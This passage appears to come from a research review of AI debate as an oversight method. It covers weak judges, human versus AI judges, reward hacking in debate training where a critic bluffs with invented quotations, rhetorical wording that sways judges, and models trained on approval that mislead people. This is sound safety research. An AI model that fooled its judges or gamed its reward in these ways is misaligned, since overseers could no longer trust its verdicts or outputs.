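The rising line is also hard to interpret. A more capable judge can answer more of the questions correctly without reading a debate, especially on TruthfulQA. The ratings come only from games with a debate, so we can't tell from them whether stronger judges benefited more from the debates.

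Engels and colleagues also estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and developers could bridge the gap in steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. The estimate is 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for their three other games, such as finding a backdoor hidden in code. A judge who tosses a coin is right in half of all debates, so a judge with a 51.7% success rate is barely useful. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher rate doesn't show that it works better.

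### Five pairs of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a test on tasks the judge could see in full. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the same experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. They later added mathematics problems.

In this version of debate, one model, the proposer, writes an answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker model then labels the answer correct or incorrect. The comparison condition is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same answer without a critic. No model has to defend an answer it believes is false, so the models' reluctance to lie, which spoiled the code pilots, matters much less.

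The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. The researchers could check every answer automatically.

The judge was scored by macro-F1 because accuracy can hide a tendency to approve everything. In a made-up example, 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves all 100 is 70% accurate but catches no mistakes. A more careful judge that approves 60 of the 70 correct answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones is 80% accurate.

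F1 measures how well the judge uses one label. Precision (p) is the share of answers given that label that deserve it, recall (r) is the share of answers deserving the label that get it, and F1 is 2pr/(p + r). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". The judge that approves everything scores 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", for a macro-F1 of 0.41. The careful judge scores 0.86 and 0.67, for a macro-F1 of 0.76. The careful judge is 10 points higher in accuracy but 35 points higher in macro-F1, so a gain in macro-F1 can seem larger than the change in verdicts that produced it.

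| Task | Debater / judge | Solved alone, debater / judge | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 10.8 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 10.9 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 0.69 | 0.83 | 7.6 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.3 points |
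| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.6 points |

Debate added about 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 for the first three pairs and had no detectable effect on the last two, where the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points. The size of the gap between debater and judge doesn't explain this difference. On code, the pair that benefited had the smallest gap in how many problems each model could solve alone.

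A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate automatically, because it rewards judges who use both labels and a judge who hears only from the proposer will approve more answers. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what a random judge would score with the same approval rates. For the Qwen3.5-122B pair, the random judge would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, so the difference in approval rates could explain about one of the 14 points. There is also a clear gain in accuracy, though it is smaller than the gain in macro-F1.

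### A useful critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The researchers scored the critic's decisions to agree or disagree and compared them with the verdicts of a judge who saw only the proposer's answer. The critic was clearly better than the judge in the three pairs where debate helped. It was slightly worse in the gpt-oss pair and less than a point better in the pair judged by Qwen3-4B. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this simpler explanation does not account for why debate helped in only some pairs.

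They also reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairs, it had done so in 91% to 100% of the full debates where its verdict was correct. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases when it heard only the proposer but in 31% when a critic also spoke, apparently because the critic's presence led it to skip its own checks.

One programming problem asks for a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, when all the other nodes are children of the root, so the root's subtree has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if s was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the supplied examples, found no fault and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case that would fail,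 the judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In another problem, the program was wrong only when n = 0, and the critic said so. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0 that wasn't in the program. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence. This was clearly the judge's failure, since the transcript contained a correct objection that required only a few lines of code to check.

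The case for two separate conditions is weaker than these examples suggest. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no useful advantage and the judge checked less, so no pair shows what happens when only one condition fails. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the two conditions from general capability. They also acknowledge that five pairs can support a hypothesis but not a general law.

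The successful judges also seem to have relied on the critic more than their checking suggests. In the Qwen3.5-122B pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to verify. The checking rates they report cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often a judge appeared to check and then accepted the critic's mistake.

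The mathematics results complicate the explanation further, because the gpt-oss judge was 5 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though it had gained nothing on code. But its macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The consultant's speeches lowered its macro-F1 to 0.682, so debate only offset the harm from a one-sided defence. On the puzzles and code, the three successful pairs scored 15 to 19 points higher with debate than with the answer alone, so their gains do not depend on a misleading consultant.

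Further argument after the critic's opening made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they read the later speeches. The critic has already read the proposer's answer when it speaks, so its opening is a reply, and the later speeches mainly let the proposer answer the critic. The researchers stress that such exchanges might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

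### The same transcripts, a stronger judge

The five pairs differ in their debaters as well as their judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also includes a cleaner comparison, in which the researchers left the Qwen3.5-122B code debates unchanged and replaced only the judge. The new judge was Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters.

| What the judge read | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
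|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Answer and proposer's defence | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Full debate | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3 with the stronger judge, which did just as well as the weaker judge with debate and much better without it. A researcher who looked only at the lead could wrongly conclude that debate works badly with strong judges. The weaker judge, helped by a critic, outperformed the stronger judge working without one.

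Replacing the weaker judge with a stronger one barely changed the score, which is evidence against blaming the weaker judge for the mistakes that remained in these debates. If it had been missing good arguments, the stronger judge should have caught some of them. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 stayed within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests that the critic was the limit. Comparing these judges can't rule out that both missed the same arguments, because the stronger one shares the critic's blind spots. A judge from another model family, or one more capable than the critic, would give a better test.

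The judge's instructions also mattered. The original prompt told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased, trace an example for itself and name a failing input before rejecting a program. In some debates where the proposer and critic were both right, the judge invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and overruled both. The researchers therefore tried a simpler prompt without these instructions. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while the debate score barely changed, which cut debate's lead to 7.3 points. The new prompt had almost no effect on the larger judge.

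About half of the original gain on code therefore came from a prompt that handicapped the judge when it had no critic. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the reliable estimate for this pair. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so the 14- and 16-point gains on puzzles may also depend partly on the prompt's wording.

### Asking less of a weak judge

If a judge is too weak to settle disputes, researchers can try to reduce the number it has to settle. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two consultants who disagree look for the source of their disagreement and can change their minds. The judge decides only after they have agreed or run out of turns. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

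The paper's mathematical analysis shows why the judge's ability matters less when the consultants can agree. Suppose they agree on the correct answer in 80% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 10% and still disagree in the remaining 10%, and the judge accepts whatever they agree on. A judge that guesses when they disagree is right 85% of the time, and one that judges those cases perfectly is right 90% of the time. In a debate where neither side can concede, the same difference in ability would raise the judge's accuracy from 50% to 100%.

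But the judge contributes very little to this result. It never catches the 10% of cases in which the consultants agree on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that dishonest models would leave the method vulnerable. The higher accuracy therefore shows that capable, cooperative models can correct each other, but not that a weak judge can supervise them. The method also resembles the answer-or-defer rule that may explain some of Bowman and colleagues' results.

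### Weakening the judge during training

A judge that does well on finished debates may do worse once debaters train against it, because training rewards them for finding its systematic errors. A model that earns approval through those errors instead of by solving the problem is reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton et al., 2026) uses a mathematics experiment to examine how a weaker judge affects reward hacking.

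The solver is Alice and the critic is Bob, and each protocol is named after the order of their turns. In A, the judge reads only Alice's solution. In AB, the judge also reads Bob's criticism of it. In ABA, the judge also reads Alice's reply to the criticism. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share, so Bob is rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution is wrong even when it is correct.

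To measure the judge, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of about 0. The careful judge in the earlier invented example scores 0.52. Kenton and colleagues count a fall in MCC during training as reward hacking, whichever side is exploiting the judge.

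The ordinary judge was only modestly weaker than the solver it supervised. It could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and peaked at 74.7% with AB, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained her directly on the correct answers. To weaken the judge, they turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The model and its knowledge stayed the same, so this is more like giving a judge less time than choosing a less expert one. It may also make a long exchange harder for the judge to follow.

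With this weakened judge, ABA kept the MCC most stable, followed by AB and then A, and Alice's accuracy ranked in the same order. The weakened judge with ABA produced nearly the same accuracy as the ordinary judge with AB, so one more turn from the stronger model made up for most of the effect of the judge's lost reasoning on Alice's accuracy. The judge's own MCC declined at a similar rate but from a lower starting point. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. In preliminary experiments with the ordinary judge, the extra turn gave no advantage.

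An extra turn helped here but rebuttals added nothing on code and puzzles, where the critic behaved differently. That critic was free to agree, and most of its errors were approvals of wrong answers. Bob, by contrast, learned in training to attack almost every solution. With the weakened judge and no reply from Alice, he often bluffed by inventing quotations or claiming that she had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. A reply is much more useful against a false objection than against an undeserved approval, which a proposer has no reason to correct.

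Alice's replies weren't good arguments, since she learned to use capital letters and accuse Bob, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics in ABA. The extra turn in ABA also gave Alice the last word, so the experiment can't show whether the judge benefited from hearing more argument or only from Bob no longer speaking last.

Kenton and colleagues also investigated whether the critic or the judge was limiting debate's performance. They kept Alice's model fixed and trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to label her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for labelling them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the ordinary judge of the correct verdict. Bob could evidently learn to recognise many mistakes that he struggled to get the judge to accept. The two rewards are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the judge was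 a bottleneck, either because it rarely moved from its initial verdict or because its verdicts were too erratic to learn from. With the Qwen models, the judge usually adopted the critic's view, and a stronger judge made no difference to debate.

A judge can also get worse without the solver getting worse. When the researchers told both Alice and Bob to mislead the weakened judge, Bob went on inventing errors throughout training and the judge's MCC got worse, but Alice reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary AB. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar pattern in another team's experiment on easier mathematics problems, where the solver improved while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. They suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, which led that team to restrict its reasoning. Bad verdicts may do limited harm in such cases because a correct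 solution still wins more often than a wrong one. Developers who want a better solver could accept this as long as nobody needs to rely on the verdicts themselves.

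## The same debates shown to people and to AI judges

If an AI judge does badly on a set of debates, people might still do well. Researchers can find out by showing the same debates to both.

Carro and colleagues published the most direct comparison in October 2026, using people and eight language models as judges. Debate seems to have helped the people, though probably by less than the 16-point rise in the main result. The evidence that AI judges respond differently is much weaker, because most of them could already answer the questions correctly.

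### Ten topics and two starting beliefs

The debates covered supersonic aircraft, printed organs, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models, exascale computing, images of black holes and planets around other stars. For each topic, the researchers wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false answer.

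The false general statement about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has built one that works reliably. One narrower question is about US policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false answer is that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

Each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words. Each had to argue consistently with its answer, so the debater with the false answer here had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed, while its opponent could point to Concorde. A judge may find such a sweeping claim easier to reject than a subtle error.

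The researchers wrote the statements themselves and acknowledge that no expert checked them. The "false" answer here is partly true, because the US government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971.

507 people took part across five conditions. They first chose between the two general statements, which let the researchers form roughly equal groups with true and false beliefs. They then answered a narrower question, read a debate about it and answered again. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast.

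### Were people only drifting towards guessing?

In the main condition, which had 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The 95% interval for the final figure is about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Because accuracy started below 50%, it would also have risen if the debates had only confused people and made their answers more random.

Two other groups read a debate and answered again before joining a group discussion. Until the discussion, their task was the same as the main group's, so their answers can help settle the question. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

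| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, main condition | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 | 21 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 | 18 |
| All debate readers | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 25 | 58 |
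| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |

The 324 debate readers started near 50% accuracy and finished at 58.6%, with an interval of about 53% to 64%. Drifting towards guesses could hardly have caused that rise, since they were already near chance. Of those who began with the wrong answer, 35% changed it, compared with 16% of those who began with the right one, whereas confused people would have abandoned both equally often. Average confidence also rose, which would be odd if people had given up and guessed.

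Confusion therefore doesn't explain the result, but the combined gain is 10 points, down from 16 in the main condition. Carro and colleagues do not present this combined figure as their main result, and pooling groups after seeing the data calls for some caution.

How much people learned is less clear. Those who began with the false general belief went from 28% to 44%, still below chance. Many of them may have stopped believing the wrong answer without becoming convinced of the right one. Those who began with the true belief rose from 65% to 70%, a change small enough to be luck.

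The researchers also tested whether a debate helped people answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy on the new question was 58.4% among 89 people, again not clearly above chance. They suggest that the benefit carries over because this is so close to 57.6%, but the interval on the difference is about 14 points either way.

### Debate against consultancy

Debate raised accuracy significantly and consultancy did not, but showing that debate did significantly better than consultancy requires comparing the two changes directly. Carro and colleagues name suitable tests in their methods but report no such comparison for people.

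A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the change in the main debate condition differed from the change in consultancy by 19 points, with an interval of about 2 to 36 (p ≈ 0.03). This difference would probably not remain significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers apply elsewhere. Including all 324 debate readers reduces it to 13 points (p ≈ 0.10). Adding more debate participants would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the consultancy group, which had 80 people.

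Consultants and debates corrected people's wrong answers about equally often, in 41% and 35% of cases. But 44% of the people who began with the right answer ended up with a wrong one after talking to a consultant, compared with 16% after a debate, a gap too large to attribute to chance. So the main advantage of the debates was that people were talked out of right answers less often.

Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy stayed about the same. A developer who used confidence to decide which verdicts to trust would be misled.

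### AI judges that mostly knew the answers

When not told what to believe, the five commercial models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before reading a debate. The table compares how the models and the pooled human readers changed their answers.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
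| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
| People | 48.5% | 58.6% | 25 of 157 | 58 of 167 |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.044), and Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). People's accuracy improved more than that of any of these models. But all five models lost a smaller share of their right answers than people did, and three of them corrected a larger share of their wrong ones.

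Accuracy before the debate explains how both can be true. If a judge starts with accuracy a, loses a share l of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, its accuracy afterwards is a(1 − l) + (1 − a)c. This is an improvement only if a is below c/(c + l). For the human readers, l was 0.16 and c was 0.35, so the threshold is about 69%. A judge that started at 85% with the same l and c would fall to 77%. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4's drop to 79% looks much like human behaviour from a higher starting point.

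This doesn't show that the models were better judges, nor does the fall in accuracy show that they were worse. Many of the people's right answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to give up, but few of the models' were. The questions the models got wrong were probably the hardest or the most badly worded.

Carro and colleagues partly accept this. They note that the facts were probably in the models' training data, which left little room for improvement, and suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They also acknowledge that the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and the commercial judges was narrow. They suggest that debate may work best with a gap of intermediate size, but call this tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. This idea also fits poorly with the human results, because people gained from debate even though Carro and colleagues presume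 they had the largest gap.

The three small open models are a clearer case of judge failure. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy also fell by about 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but only Gemma's decline was significant. The researchers showed every debate in both orders. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. We can learn almost nothing about the debate, or about people, from a judge that picks whoever speaks first.

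### A belief written into a prompt

The researchers gave each AI judge a true or false general belief in its instructions to make the judges more like the human groups. This lowered average accuracy before the debate to about 50%. After the debate, accuracy rose significantly for GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%. It hardly changed for the other three commercial models.

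GPT-5.2 was the only model to gain significantly without an assigned belief, but it gained almost nothing with one. The two models that gained with an assigned belief had not improved without one. If both set-ups measured how well a model judges debates, we would expect more overlap between the models that do well in each.

A likely reason is that a model treats a belief assigned in its prompt as an instruction. Carro and colleagues told the judge to respond "authentically" from its assigned perspective and ignore its general knowledge, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model may find these instructions contradictory, so the results may partly reflect how the judge balanced them.

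When its prompt gave it a false belief, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 16.7% of the time before the debate and 5.6% after it, although it knew most of the answers without that prompt. People who held the false belief became more accurate after the debate. GPT-5.2 may have become better at playing its assigned part after reading arguments for the false belief, so it would be strange to conclude that the debates had deceived it.

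The models' answers also followed their assigned beliefs more closely than people's answers followed their own. Before the debate, people's answers to the narrower question matched their general belief 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models given a belief in the prompt. Someone who doubts that quantum computers exist may never have connected that doubt with forecasts for 2030, so a debate can correct their answer about the forecasts without changing their general belief.

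### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority vote. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it (p = 0.028). Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The two final accuracies were the highest of any human procedure.

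Much of this larger gain comes from majority voting itself. If three people are each right with probability p and err independently, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below it. The pooled accuracy after a debate was 0.586, which gives a majority accuracy of 63%, almost exactly what the groups scored. Voting therefore magnified an improvement that individuals had already made. The voters also came from the conditions already described, so their votes are not separate evidence that debate works.

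Discussion did not improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four people discussed the debate for 3 to 10 minutes with a coordinator present, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, although their confidence rose. When each person instead deliberated with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within chance.

Voting among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant gain. This result has little bearing on voting in general because the researchers wrote the majority's belief into the prompts. Panels with a true-belief majority rose from 88.9% to 95.5%, while those with a false-belief majority stayed at 12.1%. There were equal numbers of each, so the average could hardly be far from 50%.

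Discussion between copies of the same model sometimes lowered accuracy. When three copies had to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). When they did not have to agree, a judge who was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding a wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. This difference was not significant.

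Seven judges drawn from several models did better, rising from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion (p = 0.006). These judges also had varied demographic profiles, so the researchers cannot say whether the mixture of models or the profiles helped. They call all the panel results preliminary.

### Beliefs about COVID-19

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used a topic on which people had firmer opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose 68 people from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical. GPT-4o argued about 121 factual claims, such as that home-made masks block less than surgical ones, and cited reference sources. Judges could question the debaters or the consultant over three rounds.

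Each method had 448 sessions, with each person judging several claims. Accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 61.4% before to 60.0% after. With debate, it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Accuracy was already well above chance before the debate, so a drift towards guessing could not have caused the rise. Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics the advantage was about 5 percentage points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.2).

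The changes of mind follow the same pattern as in the 2026 study. Human judges with mainstream views went from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions with either method, but they went from right to wrong in 23% of consultancy sessions and 9% of debates. Both studies, which used different topics and debaters, suggest that an opponent makes it harder to argue people out of a correct answer.

Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges, with better results. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B 70.7%, about the same as people. When GPT-4o took on a participant's demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs, it scored 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters were also given the profile. These final scores include the effect of any prior knowledge the models had about the pandemic. GPT-4o was also the debater, so when it judged, there was no gap in capability between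 judge and debaters.

People and AI judges were equally accurate, but their mistakes only partly overlapped. GPT-4o judged every claim that a person had judged, and the two reached the same verdict on 67.9% of debates. Combined with their accuracies, this implies that both were wrong in about 14% of debates. The person was therefore wrong in about 46% of the debates that GPT-4o got wrong, compared with 30% of debates overall.

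The profiles did not help GPT-4o match the participants' judgments after a debate; agreement was 66.1% when it had them. In consultancy, they raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. Two people would also disagree about some debates, so 68% agreement may be closer to the achievable maximum than it seems.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that AI judges with profiles have potential for supervising advanced models because they are more accurate than people. That may be right if the aim is to replace human judges. But these judges score 8 points higher than the people they imitate, which makes them a poor substitute for finding out how people would respond to a debate.

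### Training AI judges to stand in for people

Researchers can also train a model on human verdicts instead of describing a person in a prompt. Arnesen and colleagues did this with their GPT-4-Turbo judge. The untrained model overstated its confidence when asked for it. After training it, they used the probability it assigned to each debater's name as the next word instead of its stated confidence. The trained judge was also more accurate.

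The researchers needed a reliable source of rewards for training debaters, and accuracy and calibration are the right tests for that. But a judge can pass both tests without being fooled by the same arguments that fool people. A debater trained against such a judge could learn tricks that would fail with people, or never discover the ones that work on them.

Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 as a judge on 569 examples from debates between people. Training it to predict only the correct answer improved its performance to match Claude 2.1's, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse. They suspect that copying people's reasoning kept the model from learning to weigh arguments efficiently in its own way. If so, training a judge to be accurate may conflict with training it to reason like a person.

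Models and people can agree quite well on the quality of arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues in which strong AI judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), people and models rated debate speeches. Some models agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another, and larger models generally agreed with people more. Strong models still tended to give lower scores than people, so a model can rank speeches much as people would while using a stricter scale. But a speech's rating doesn't show whether the judge would believe a false claim in it.

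Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described their group's plan to train AI judges to be better proxies for human judges, mainly for speed. The group still expected to use human judges when training a model, and wanted far more validation before replacing them with AI judges. Agreement on the debates that people get wrong would be especially useful evidence, because a proxy that is merely accurate will not reproduce the human mistakes that debaters could learn to exploit.

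## Judges swayed by how an argument is put

If debaters learn to exploit human mistakes, some of those mistakes will probably come from how an argument is written. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rewrote one side's argument in AI debates without changing the underlying evidence. People's verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. This is good evidence that people can be poor judges, but weaker evidence against debate, because the opponent had no chance to answer the rewritten argument.

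### Rewriting one side of a detective story

Liu's team, at Brown University, used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect whom earlier readers had strongly suspected. The judge has not read the story. Each side presents some facts, makes its accusation and then rebuts the other's case. The debaters may interpret the evidence differently but are told not to invent any.

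The researchers produced a plain debate for each story, then altered it by making one side's argument longer, adding technical language, including flawed reasoning, or moving information so that it would anchor the judge's view. They left out confirmation bias, which Recchia and colleagues had studied, because it is hard to induce through text alone. They made two versions of each alteration for each side, which gave 16 altered debates and one plain one per story, or 68 debates across the four stories.

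The 369 participants, recruited through Prolific, each judged one debate. They had to spend a minimum time on every turn and earned an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit.

Altering the wording of the true side as well as the false one shows whether the wording sways judges regardless of which side is correct. If the researchers had altered only the false side and accuracy had fallen, the new wording might have persuaded judges, or it might have confused them so that more of them guessed. Confusion moves accuracy towards 50% whichever side is altered, whereas persuasive wording lowers accuracy when the false side uses it and raises accuracy when the true side does. If the researchers had altered only the true side, a rhetorical trick could have looked like an aid to judgement.

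Liu and colleagues estimated the influence with this model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βX

P is the probability that a participant chooses the side that speaks first. X is 1 if that side has the alteration, −1 if its opponent has it, and 0 in a plain debate. The constant α reflects how often participants choose the first side regardless of the alteration, and β measures the alteration's effect. Participants chose the first side 67% of the time when it had the alteration and 50% of the time when its opponent did. The average shift is half of that difference, estimated from the model as 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

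| Alteration | Shift towards the altered side | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Technical language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Flawed reasoning | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |

None of the four kinds had a significant effect on its own. Only about 75 people judged each one, which is too few to show whether all four work or only some do. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so their estimated effect, the largest of the four, may be partly due to content.

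Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the order was the same in every version of a story, so the comparison is between one pair of stories and another, and one pair may have been harder.

The two figures average about 52%, so people were close to guessing, and unsure people are easier to sway. Under the model, a change that moves an evenly divided group by about 9 points would move a group in which 90% agree by only about 3.

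### How the researchers chose the debates

Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues showed each altered debate and its plain version to six AI judges. They kept the altered debate only if at least one AI judge moved towards the altered side and none moved away from it. Otherwise they generated another version.

The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of examples that had already swayed an AI judge, not the effect of greater length or more jargon in general. Unselected examples would probably have less effect. The human result isn't circular, because no person took part in the selection, but the same debates can't fairly show whether people are easier to sway than AI judges.

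This kind of selection is realistic for a trained debater, because training also selects arguments that win. A debater trained on human verdicts might find wording that sways people more than anything six AI judges could pick out. However, Liu and colleagues told their models which strategies to use, so the experiment doesn't show that training would lead to those strategies.

### An opponent who could not answer

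To hold everything else constant, the researchers rewrote only one side's argument and rebuttal and left the opponent's speeches as they were in the plain debate. The opponent therefore rebuts the original argument and can't point out a fallacy the researchers added later or restate the added jargon in plain words.

This measures the judge cleanly, but it removes the part of debate that is supposed to protect her. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that presentation can influence people "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond". The opponent in their experiment spoke, but never in response to the altered argument. A fairer test of debate would let the opponent read the altered speech before replying.

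The experiment also has no debates in which both sides use the same trick. In most debate training, both debaters are copies of one model and have the same incentive to learn the trick. If it helps both equally, its effects might cancel out. It would be a more serious problem for debate if it helped the false side more, but the main analysis can't detect this because it assigns both sides the same β.

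There is some evidence that a warning from the opponent would help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others (p = 0.014). But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may find more fault with a side they have just rejected.

Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists, as some researchers have proposed for courts. Checklists seem worth testing, although the participants who focused on physical evidence may just have been better at detective stories.

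### Models trained on approval

In 2024, Wen and colleagues studied whether training leads a model to produce misleading arguments even when it isn't instructed to. In addition to the code experiment, in which students accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained, they ran one with QuALITY questions. A small model, Llama 2 7B, had to choose between two answers and defend its choice. Its reward came from another model that predicted human ratings. The researchers trained this reward model on people's verdicts about similar arguments in one version, and on general preferences from Chatbot Arena in the other.

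Thirty-five people then had three minutes, with the passage available, to decide which answer was correct.

| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Code, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

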